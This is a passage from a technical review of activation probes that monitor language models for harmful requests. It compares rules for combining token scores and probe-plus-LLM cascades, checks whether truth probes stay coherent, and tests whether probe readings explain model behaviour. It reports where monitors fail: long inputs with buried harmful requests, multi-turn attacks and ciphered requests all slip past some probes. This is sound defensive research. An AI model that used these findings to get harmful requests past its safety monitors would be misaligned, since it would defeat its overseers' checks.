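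### The rules on real prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. They list 3,175 training prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation. In their overview of the data, they also mark harmless security questions as training examples, but the list does not include them.

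Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on separate short prompts. The test set added harmless security questions, multi-turn conversations and long inputs. The ordinary long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens and consisted of a short coding request attached to whole code repositories. For the long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. In the main experiments, they did not train the probes on long inputs.

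| Rule | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention weighting | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 30.5% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of rolling means, with attention | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

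On short attacks, the rules differ by less than seven percentage points, so a team that tested only short prompts would have little reason to prefer one. On long attacks, the mean and attention rules miss nearly all of them. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe triggers too rarely on long inputs, although they describe it at one point as "overtriggering" on them.

The first two rows show the effect of the rule alone, because both use linear probes trained with the mean. Changing the rule after training cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7% and raised false alarms from 0.5% to 13.6%. The same pattern appeared when Kramár and colleagues trained probes with attention weighting and then switched to MultiMax. Missed long attacks fell from 87.9% to zero and false alarms rose from zero to 44%, so the token scores already contained evidence of the attacks before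 the switch.

More heads give MultiMax more chances to pick a stray token. A version trained with 20 heads falsely flagged 82% of the long ordinary inputs, compared with 7.8% for the version in the table.

More varied training data can also solve the problem. When Kramár and colleagues added long inputs to the attention probe's training data, the probe missed 1.3% of long attacks instead of 87.9%, with false alarms on 1.2% of ordinary long inputs. It also missed 29.3% of multi-turn attacks instead of 35.9%. Training cost 22 times as much, because activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the processors' memory.

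Kramár and colleagues compare the probes overall using a weighted test error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Long training data reduced the attention probe's error from 3.53% to 2.38%. The rolling-means probe reached 2.64% without long training data, so a better rule for combining scores achieved about three-quarters of that improvement with far fewer resources.

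A third design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe with an error of 2.53%. The probe was trained on short prompts, but the search had scored candidate designs partly on long ones, so its success on long inputs is less surprising. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, this probe and the rolling-means probe each beat the other about half the time, so the results don't show which is better. The rolling-means probe beat plain attention in more than 99% of samples.

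The advantage of rolling means depends on how much length changes between training and test examples. On public datasets where both came from the same source, Kramár and colleagues found that plain attention did at least as well as any other rule, and most others scored within 0.01 AUROC of it.

Answer length may matter even at modest scales. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which tests probes for false claims in long answers, compares answers of up to 256 tokens with answers of up to 1,024 tokens from the same model. The maximum beat the mean by 0.081 AUROC on the shorter set and by 0.121 on the longer one. The two sets also differed in their prompts and their mix of true and false answers, so length may not account for all of the increase.

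The best rule can also differ between concepts in one library. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compares ways of reducing a text's activations to a single vector before applying a probe. Using the last token's activation worked best for environmental content, while taking the maximum of each dimension across tokens worked best for social and governance content. Applying one rule to every probe in a library would therefore make some of them perform worse than they could.

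### Every token and every layer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an all-layer probe that Anthropic developed to monitor replies while its Claude models write them. At every token, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list and scores that list. Wu and Wei later tested this probe, whose advantage over a last-token probe depends on model size and the number of labels.

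Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, not to individual tokens. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text, and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, even though that text should score as harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this in two steps. They first average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens. They then calculate the loss at each position and weight it by the exponential of the smoothed score, so that positions whose scores indicate likely harm count most. With smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2, the weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore has almost no effect on training, but a high score in a harmless exchange has a large effect.

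When the monitor is running, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number between tokens. The monitor acts as soon as the average passes the threshold, which amounts to comparing the average's maximum over the whole reply with the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about weapons from Claude Sonnet 4, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the all-layer probe. Using fewer layers gave worse results, as did removing either the smoothing or the weighting, and removing both was worst. They cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the rule would perform on inputs as long as those in the Gemini study.

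An alternative is to train one probe per layer and combine their outputs. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on probes that detect sabotage and deception, converts each layer's score to a probability and averages the probabilities. It excludes any layer whose probe had an average training loss of 0.6 or higher, which is close to the roughly 0.69 expected from guessing. None of the six layers was excluded.

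Averaging the scores of separate probes can't use one layer to correct another, because each probe reads only its own layer. Suppose one layer contains the sum of a value for harm and a value for French, and a later layer contains the value for French alone. A joint probe can subtract the second number from the first and recover the value for harm exactly. However, a joint probe needs new weights for a deeper model, while an average works unchanged for any number of layers.

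### Evidence from several windows

Both the maximum and the weighted loss emphasise a few high-scoring tokens, which may just be alarming words. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to make probes rely on more evidence. They kept the 16-token windows but trained the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows in each exchange. On harmless exchanges, they also penalised variation between window scores, giving higher-scoring windows more weight. Applying this penalty to harmful exchanges tended to reduce accuracy, perhaps because real evidence of harm can appear in several separate places.

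Their main measure resembles AUROC but covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score on biological weapons rose from 65.4% with the method of Cunningham and colleagues to 78.8% with eight windows, and to 82.2% when the penalty was added. The gains on chemical weapons were much smaller, from 78.9% to 81.0% with the windows and 81.7% with both. On general high-stakes conversations, the full method gained at most 1.1 points on any of three models. Those conversations had less evidence to combine, because they averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons exchanges.

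He and colleagues also ran one of the few tests of fixed rules on models of different sizes. They refitted the probes on three Qwen3 models and measured performance on chemical weapons. The softmax rule in the table is attention weighting with weights set by the harm score itself.

| Model | Softmax rule | Method of Cunningham and colleagues | Eight windows with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.6% | 73.5% | 76.2% |
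| 14B | 66.7% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| 32B | 70.6% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

The methods rank in the same order as the model grows, and the new method's lead over Cunningham and colleagues' method does not shrink. Switching to the new method on the 8B model helped almost as much as keeping the old method and moving to the 32B model. These results support reusing a combining rule on larger models if its probes are refitted. But the measure ignores thresholds, so it can't show whether a threshold chosen for the 8B model would work for the 32B model.

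The explanation for the gain is less convincing. He and colleagues say their method in effect requires several windows to support a verdict. But the windows overlap, with a new one ending at every token, so a single stray token in the middle of a text appears in 16 of them. If that token scores 31 and all the others score −1, each of those 16 windows averages 1. The average of the top eight windows is then also 1, the same as the maximum.

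When running the probes, He and colleagues also apply the same kind of moving average to both their own probe and that of Cunningham and colleagues. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from the weights learned in the new training, not from a stricter decision rule.

### When the scores themselves are wrong

Changing the combination rule without changing the probe's training helps identify the cause of a failure. If performance recovers, as it did for missed long attacks in the Gemini study, the rule was the cause. If every rule does badly, the token scores are probably the cause.

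A better rule for combining scores can also expose errors in the scores themselves. *Attention at Absolute Zero* describes networks that learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16. On larger sets, attention spreads its weight over too many items, so the paper replaces it with a strict maximum. This fixed the spreading, but the networks were still right on only 36.3% of sets with 4,096 items. Their scores contained small errors that didn't matter when the items' priorities were far apart. With thousands of items, the gaps between neighbouring priorities were smaller than the errors.

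The Gemini study's results on multi-turn conversations suggest that the probe scores themselves are at least partly at fault. The moving-average rule missed 5.4% of the attacks but flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. Attention weighting missed 35.9% of the attacks and flagged 3.3% of the harmless conversations. The rolling-means probe missed 26.3% and flagged 11.5%. No rule in the study kept both error rates below 10%. The percentages for harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that test set probably contains only 61 conversations, and small differences in those percentages mean little.

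He and colleagues wrote 448 harmless prompts that mention dangerous organisms or toxins, for example in crossword clues and translation requests. Every probe they tested, as well as a language model trained as a classifier, did worse on these prompts than on their main biological tests. Their method beat Cunningham and colleagues' method by 1.5 points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3. Most of the probes also flagged harmless strategy questions about a video game that involves spreading a disease. Averaging scores over more windows can't help when a whole conversation resembles a harmful one.

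In such cases, changing the probe's input may help more than changing the rule. He and colleagues probed what the layers that process each token separately add to the running list of numbers passed from layer to layer, rather than the list itself. On chemical weapons, this raised the score by 6.6 to 12 points on three models, whereas their new method of combining windows had raised it by less than 3.

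No rule for combining probe scores can recover information that the model lacks. When He and colleagues encoded requests in ciphers that Llama could not decode, probes using four such rules had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.67. After they trained Llama to decode the ciphers, the same probes, without retraining, reached 0.96 to 0.99.

### Passing uncertain inputs to a language model

If the scores are unreliable only for some inputs, a monitor can pass those inputs to a more capable judge, an arrangement called a cascade. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's final score. Their monitor accepts inputs below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model instructed to look for cyber-attacks.

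The rolling-means probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone had an error of 2.04%, at more than 10,000 times the cost. A cascade of the two had a lower error than either, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for every input. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

Sending a random 8% of inputs to Flash would have reduced the error only to about 2.59%, so the benefit comes from choosing the inputs the probe is uncertain about. Beyond a certain point, sending more inputs increased the error, because the probe was right about some inputs that Flash misclassified. On long attacks, for example, Flash missed 6.1% and the probe missed 3.0%. However, the error bars are wide, and the best cascade was chosen by comparing thresholds on the test data, so it looks somewhat better than it would in use.

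Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from a smaller Claude model. For those exchanges, the final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Using both scores helps because the probe and the classifier are less likely to make the same errors than two classifiers are.

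The system flagged 0.05% of traffic and used about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier classifier that checked every exchange. Part of that saving came from the newer classifier, which itself used about a third as much compute as the earlier one.

A cascade can't catch a harmful input that the probe scores as clearly harmless. In the earlier example, the mean rule gave a 10,000-token input with a harmful passage a score of −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for a completely harmless one. The language model would receive the harmful input only if the monitor passed on nearly every long input.

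## Whether separate probe readings fit into one consistent account

A rule such as the maximum of rolling means combines many scores for one concept into one verdict. Describing a whole model also requires combining verdicts on different concepts and from different kinds of input. Those verdicts can contradict one another even when each probe is usually right.

### What logic requires of a truth probe

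Contradictions are easiest to find in truth probes, because logic determines which statements can be true together. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four requirements for treating something inside a language model as a belief. It should be accurate on settled facts, coherent, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

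Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement is narrower than coherence across a whole library of probes. A probe's readings should be logically consistent or, if they express degrees of belief, obey the laws of probability. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading. The probe should also work on logical combinations of sentences it can read, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Herrmann and Levinstein expect only approximate coherence, since people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

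For a probe that outputs probabilities, these laws set exact limits. If P(p) is the probability that the probe gives to statement p, then

P(not p) = 1 − P(p)

P(p) + P(q) − 1 ≤ P(p and q) ≤ the smaller of P(p) and P(q)

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to the statement about Proust. To be coherent, its reading for the sentence joining them with "and" must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. We can check this without labels. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" must still add up to 1.

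AUROC can't replace this check. A probe that gives 0.95 to every true conjunction and 0.85 to every false one has an AUROC of 1. But if it also gives 0.1 to one part of a false conjunction, its reading of 0.85 for the whole conjunction is far above the limit, which is at most 0.1.

However, coherence alone does not identify truth. Burns and colleagues (2022) trained probes without labels, optimizing for a version of coherence. The probe assigns probabilities to a statement and its negation, and training pushes the two to add up to 1 and stay away from 0.5. Many properties other than truth can meet these conditions, such as being true in some imagined world. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the method was fragile in their earlier tests.

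### Negation, conjunction and added context

Those earlier tests also covered probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on labelled statements without negations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

Bürger and colleagues (2024) found that the direction separating true from false affirmative statements differs from the direction that separates true from false statements when both affirmative and negated ones are included. This difference would arise if probes trained only on affirmative sentences also picked up the association between a city and its country, as Marks and Tegmark suggested.

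*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested whether the two directions converge in more capable models. It trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. It included Llama-3.1-8B, which lets readers compare model sizes within each generation of Llama.

| Generation | Smaller model | Topics passed | Larger model | Topics passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
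| Llama-2 | 7B | 0 of 6 | 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 4 of 6 | 70B | 5 of 6 |

The assistant version of the 70B model passed all six, while the assistant versions of the other models scored the same as the base models. This is some evidence that truth probes become more consistent as models grow. But passing required only an AUROC above 0.5, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass. The choice of layer may also affect the results, as it did for other probes tested on negation. In Llama-2-7B, the measure used to choose the layer had a clear peak for only one topic, so the model's score of zero may be due to a poorly chosen layer.

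The study also trained Llama-3.1-8B probes on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". The probes beat chance on every topic, though they did worse with "or" than with "and" on three. These tests compare a probe's reading for each compound statement with the statement's label, not with the readings for its parts, so they don't show whether the readings stay within the limits above.

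The study placed five worked examples before each multiple-choice question. The probes were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones whether all five examples were correct or three were wrong. So false statements earlier in a prompt do not necessarily distort a probe's reading of the final answer.

The same probes also worked on questions about a given passage and on summaries of news articles, where a correct answer is one that the text supports. That is useful, but it means "true" has two meanings. If a passage states something false, an answer that follows it is supported by the text but factually wrong. Even if the probes score well on both kinds of data, a user can't tell which meaning applies to a particular reading.

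The coherence requirement also covers rewording. Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, looked for directions along which activations stay steady when a fact is reworded. They subtracted the activations of paraphrases from each other and kept the 20 directions with the smallest differences. They used only the values along those directions to match new paraphrases to the right fact among others of the same type.

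Accuracy averaged 81.6% across eight models, compared with 64.5% for the full activations. GPT-2, the smallest at 124 million parameters, reached 85.3% and beat four of the seven larger models. A model therefore doesn't need to be large to have directions that persist when the wording changes, although Grant and Wang tested fact matching, not truth probes.

The model relies on the directions that change most with wording. When Grant and Wang removed 20 of them from Mistral-7B, the share of facts it recalled fell from 46.7% to zero. When they removed comparable random directions instead, the share was 47.0%. A probe library that read only the directions that stay steady across wordings might be more coherent, but it would omit much of what the model relies on.

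### A vote among consistent probe sets

Even if each set of probes is coherent, combining their readings by a rule can produce an incoherent account. Suppose we apply three sets of probes, perhaps from three layers, to the same request. Let p be "the user wants production steps" and q be "the product is a weapon". The request is harmful only if both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
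| Probe set 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Probe set 2 | yes | no | no |
| Probe set 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Three probe sets can each give consistent answers even though the majority answers are that p is true, q is true and "p and q" is false. If each set's answers were drawn at random from the four consistent combinations, this would happen in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. As the number of sets increased, the share would approach 25%. Real probe sets agree more often than random ones would, so the problem should be rarer in practice.

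The same arithmetic weakens one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples. They list "most Westerners believe it" among the properties that a coherent probe might detect instead of truth. But most Westerners could believe p and most could believe q while only a minority believe both. Testing conjunctions as well as negations could therefore rule out some of these alternatives to truth.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that replacing the majority with another voting rule does not solve the problem. Their theorem applies to two or more judges who give verdicts on at least p, q, "p and q" and the negations of these. No rule can meet all of the following conditions:

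- **Universal domain.** The rule works for any combination of judges' verdicts, as long as each judge is consistent, answers every question and accepts whatever follows from the answers.
- **Anonymity.** Swapping the judges does not change the result.
- **Systematicity.** The result for each statement depends only on the judges' verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
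- **Rational output.** The combined verdicts meet the same standards of consistency and completeness as each judge's.

List and Pettit wrote about groups of people, such as courts and committees. Applying the theorem to probes is an inference, and it does not establish how often real probe sets would produce the contradiction.

Systematicity is probably the easiest condition to drop. The rule could count votes only on p and q, then derive "p and q" from the results. In the example, it would then flag the request even though two of the three sets classify it as harmless. Voting only on "p and q" would let the request through. A team would have to choose between these rules based on which error is worse, and decide which statements to treat as basic.

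Dropping anonymity means giving some sets more weight than others, but modest differences don't prevent the contradiction. The example still produces it with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Giving one set more than half the total weight would prevent it, but that set alone would then determine every verdict.

A rule can also leave some questions open. Suppose it accepts a verdict only when more than two-thirds of the sets support it. If it accepted p, accepted q and rejected "p and q", fewer than a third of the sets would oppose each verdict, so at least one set would hold all three. No consistent set can do that, so the rule avoids the contradiction, but in the example it reaches no verdicts at all.

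The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts, so averaging probabilities is another way to avoid its result. If every set's probabilities stay within the limits for "and", their averages do too. Treating the answers in the table as probabilities of 1 and 0 gives averages of 2/3 for p, 2/3 for q and 1/3 for "p and q". These averages are coherent because 1/3 is the lowest value the limits allow for "p and q".

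The contradiction returns if the rule then applies a threshold of 0.5 to each average. A team that wants a coherent account should therefore keep the probabilities and treat its alarms as separate decisions. This works only if each set is coherent before averaging, and training probes separately does not ensure that.

### Explanations that hold on one region of inputs

Even without a vote, readings may not fit together because each probe works only on some inputs. For example, a probe for detecting instructed lies may fail on role-play. *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability* (Wang, 2026) offers a mathematical framework for studying when such local explanations combine into one. It is a set of seminar slides and includes no experiments on real models.

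In this framework, a system takes its current state and an input and produces a next state and an output. An explanation is a second, usually simpler system, together with a translation from the original's states, inputs and outputs into simpler ones. Probes can supply the translation. The main requirement is that translating and then running the simpler system gives the same result as running the original and then translating. The explanation therefore has to predict what happens next as well as label the current state accurately.

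Wang's example is a sentiment counter with four states, from 0 to 3. A positive input raises the counter by one unless it is already at 3, and a negative input lowers it by one unless it is already at 0. States 0 and 1 translate to "negative", and states 2 and 3 to "positive".

| State | Translation | Next state after a positive input | Translation of next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | negative | 1 | negative |
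| 1 | negative | 2 | positive |
| 2 | positive | 3 | positive |
| 3 | positive | 3 | positive |

An explanation with only the states "negative" and "positive" fails because the effect of a positive input on "negative" depends on whether the original is in state 0 or state 1. The effect of a negative input on "positive" likewise depends on whether the original is in state 2 or state 3. An exact explanation therefore needs all four states and is no simpler than the original.

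Wang uses this example to show that gluing can fail. Gluing means combining local explanations that agree where their regions overlap into a single explanation that matches each of them on its own region. Mathematicians call a system of local descriptions a sheaf if this can always be done in exactly one way. Wang describes a negative-leaning region and a positive-leaning region that overlap in states 1 and 2. Each region has a two-state explanation, but no two-state explanation covers both.

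If the example's negative-leaning region contains states 0, 1 and 2, as the overlap suggests, then states 0 and 1 already conflict inside that region. The two-state explanation would then fail before anyone tried to combine it with another. The example is better evidence that grouping states can hide differences in what they do next.

Whether explanations agree also depends on what counts as agreement. Wang distinguishes explanations that share internal states from those that only produce the same outputs. For instance, two sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds may produce nearly the same reconstructions but learn different latents.

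### Three regions that agree only in pairs

Real probes make errors, so Wang also allows explanations that are wrong by up to a tolerance ε. Once explanations can have small errors, every pair of regions may be compatible even though the whole collection is not.

Suppose three inputs come from three regions that look the same to the person using the explanation, so the explanation has to give them all the same output. The output consists of two scores, and the correct outputs for the three inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866), which form a triangle with sides of length 1. The midpoint of each side is 0.5 from both of its ends, so a single output can be within 0.5 of the correct outputs for any two inputs. The best single output for all three is the centre of the triangle, (0.5, 0.289), which is 0.577 from each corner. So if the tolerance is at least 0.5 but less than 0.577, any two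 of the regions can share an explanation but all three can't.

Wang uses Helly's theorem, a 1923 result in geometry, to derive how many regions to check together. The acceptable outputs for each region form a ball of radius ε around the correct one, and one explanation can serve all the regions if all the balls share a point. The balls are convex, meaning that each contains the straight line between any two of its points. By Helly's theorem, if every k + 1 convex sets in a k-dimensional collection share a point, they all do, so it is enough to check the regions k + 1 at a time.

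| Output of the explanation | Regions to check together |
|---|---|
| Exact labels, with no tolerance | 2 |
| Probabilities for k classes | k |
| k unrestricted scores | k + 1 |

One score requires checking regions only in pairs, but two scores require checking them three at a time, as the triangle shows. A library of 100 scores would require checking them 101 at a time. For 200 regions, the number of such groups has 59 digits, too many to check one by one.

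The problem is milder than it looks from this number. If outputs agree in pairs within ε, Jung's theorem guarantees a single output within √(2k/(k + 1))·ε of them all, where k is the number of scores. For two scores the factor is 1.155, which matches the triangle, and it stays below 1.415 for any number of scores. A team could therefore check only pairs and accept an error up to 42% larger than the one it tested.

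Whether the readings fit together also depends on how a team measures error. If it sets a separate tolerance for each unrestricted score, it can look for an acceptable value one score at a time, and pairwise checks are enough to show whether one exists. The obstruction in the triangle then disappears. Separate tolerances suit a library in which each probe has its own threshold.

The theorem also covers only explanations without internal states, so it doesn't apply to the sentiment counter. Wang acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee continuity, so the combined explanation could give very different outputs for nearly identical inputs. Even if an output within the tolerance exists for every input, there may be no simple rule that produces it, and a person would need such a rule to understand the model. Wang leaves open how often real transformers have such obstructions and how to measure them.

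### Measuring obstructions on a frozen model

*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) measures related obstructions on real models, though not the ones in Wang's theorem. It questions whether one dictionary of features can describe a layer in every context, and instead treats the layer as an atlas, a collection of local maps that may not fit together.

Javidnia ran Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on encyclopedia articles, web text and code, and saved about 200,000 activations from layer 16. An algorithm sorted them into 128 clusters, each with its own local coordinate system, or chart. The axes of each chart are the 32 directions in which the cluster's activations vary most. To translate between neighbouring charts, Javidnia took activations near the border between them, fitted a linear map from one set of coordinates to the other, and kept only the part of the map that rotates or reflects.

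The first obstruction is jamming, where a chart has more features active at once than it has room for. If k directions have to fit into r dimensions, the sum of the squared cosines between all ordered pairs is at least

k²/r − k

when k is larger than r. For three features in two dimensions, this is 9/2 − 3 = 1.5. The earlier example with directions 120° apart reaches exactly this minimum, because each of its six ordered pairs has a cosine of −0.5 and contributes 0.25. Javidnia weights each overlap by its relevance to the model's next-token predictions and then calculates an amount of interference that a chart can't avoid.

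The second, shearing, compares two ways of translating between neighbouring charts. One is the map fitted to the activations near their border, and the other comes from comparing the charts' axes directly. The score is 0 if the two translations are identical and 1 if they are exactly opposite.

The third is holonomy, the mismatch that remains after going around a loop of charts. Suppose three charts form a loop, and the translation at each step is off by a 15° rotation in the same direction. Redrawing the axes of the second and third charts can remove the mismatch from two steps, but the third step is then off by 45°. No choice of axes can remove the mismatch from all three steps. In the Llama model, Javidnia could remove the mismatch from the 89 connections needed to link 90 charts. Each of the 84 other connections closed a loop, and the mismatch left on it equalled that loop's holonomy.

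The table gives the results for Llama and two other models. The last row shows the results when Javidnia replaced the axes of every Llama chart with random ones.

| Model | Charts with guaranteed interference | Average shearing | Average holonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 of 40 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38 of 40 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40 of 40 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, random axes | not measured | 0.64 | 1.00 |

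If the mismatch were an equal rotation in every plane, Llama's shearing would amount to about 23° per step and its holonomy to about 46° per loop. One loop with random axes had a holonomy of 1.045, although Javidnia describes the range as 0 to 1. Grant and Wang explain that random rotations give about 1 on this scale, while the maximum is about 1.41. A holonomy of 0.55 is therefore just over half the random level.

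The jamming result follows partly from the method. Javidnia trained a separate dictionary of 128 to 512 directions for each chart, and directions must overlap whenever they outnumber the available dimensions. A simpler measure of jamming, the number of active features divided by the effective number of dimensions, did not track measured interference consistently across models. The correlation was 0.63 for Llama, 0.03 for Qwen and −0.08 for Gemma.

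The holonomy results were stable when Javidnia changed the random seed, the number of clusters or the number of neighbours. But some of the measured mismatch may come from poorly fitted translations. After Javidnia removed the least reliable ones, average holonomy fell from 0.55 to 0.46, though the number of loops also fell from 84 to 17. Average holonomy also varied by layer within the Llama model, from 0.43 at layer 12 to 0.67 at layer 4, a wider range than between models.

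It is also unclear whether these mismatches affect probes. Javidnia acknowledges that shearing depends on how axes are compared, and that the translations are only linear. A more direct test would train a probe in one chart and check whether it fails more often in charts with a larger mismatch. The results show that the main directions of variation change between contexts, but a "harmful request" direction could still stay the same.

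### Loops of paraphrases and the question of size

Random axes are a lenient comparison because they remove all alignment between charts. Grant and Wang used a stricter comparison in a similar experiment. They built loops from facts and their paraphrases in four models and measured the holonomy around them. They then shuffled the paraphrases among facts of the same type and measured the holonomy again.

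On Javidnia's scale, holonomy was between 0.63 and 0.78 with the real paraphrases and between 0.61 and 0.71 with the shuffled ones. The difference was not statistically significant for any model. Holonomy also fell as Grant and Wang used more samples for each sentence, so noise accounts for some of it. With only 11 loops and at most six samples per sentence, their test could have missed a real effect. But the test shows that holonomy well above zero is not enough to conclude that a model treats particular facts inconsistently.

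Grant and Wang had more success with loops that run across layers. They arranged pairs of paraphrases in a grid, with one row for each layer. Each square contains the same two sentences at two consecutive layers. There are two routes from the first sentence at the lower layer to the second sentence at the upper layer, one that changes the sentence first and one that changes the layer first. The harmonic mass is the share of the total squared differences in the grid that comes from disagreement between such routes. Purely random differences would give 0.25 in a grid of two layers.

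They compared this figure with how well each model resisted steering. They measured resistance by adding a random direction to the activations and counting how often the model still named the right fact.

| Model | Harmonic mass, 2 layers | Harmonic mass, 16 layers | Facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 39.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.096 | 34.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 36.0% |
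| Phi-2 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.036 | – | 9.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.079 | 0.028 | 4.2% |

With two layers, the models with more harmonic mass preserved fewer facts (rank correlation of magnitude 0.90). With 16 layers, this pattern does not hold, because Qwen has the highest harmonic mass but is one of the three most robust models. Grant and Wang say that predicting fragility would take more than six models.

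The interpretation of harmonic mass is also uncertain, because the measure depends on a rotation that Grant and Wang fit to align one layer's axes with the next layer's. By their derivation, the mass would be zero without this rotation. A layer that rotated both paraphrases in the same way could therefore produce harmonic mass even though it treated them consistently.

Neither study establishes how such obstructions change with model size. Javidnia's three models all have 2 to 3 billion parameters. Grant and Wang's six models cover a wider range of sizes, but they come from five families and differ in their training. Size is not the only influence, since Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are almost the same size but their harmonic mass with two layers differs by a factor of nearly 80.

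Nobody appears to have measured these obstructions at several sizes within one model family. Llama-2 would be a good place to start, because under random steering the 13B model preserved 32.1% of facts and the 7B model preserved 4.2%. If harmonic mass tracks fragility, it should be much lower in the 13B model than in the 7B model, but the 13B model is not among the six. The test would take little compute, since Grant and Wang's method needs only 30 pairs of paraphrases and one run of the model per sentence.

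## Whether the combined readings account for what the model does

Even if a library's readings are accurate and fit together, they may not explain the model's behaviour, because the model may not use what the probes read. Suppose the invented network from the earlier example refuses the French request about counterfeit notes, and the library correctly describes the request as harmful, French and containing a false statement. If the network refuses every text that mentions counterfeiting, that description doesn't explain the refusal.

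*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, so that a probe can read it. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. It must also be possible to mislead the model by inserting the information from another input. A successful probe is evidence only for the first condition, and only when compared with a control.

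### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested how well a probe can do by memorising labels instead of reading the concept from the activations. In the main task, the probe predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 labels, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word one of those labels at random, so "dog" might count as a verb wherever it occurs, and "ran" as a preposition. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

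Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any labelling of words, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy.

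Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 and 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. Comparing accuracy across model sizes could mislead in the same way. A larger model's activation vectors are longer, so a linear probe refitted to them has more weights. The extra weights may help it memorise, so part of its improvement could also appear on a control task.

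*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real text, keeps one label throughout the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other results suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume that activations carry no information about the random labels, but activations that identify a word also determine its label.

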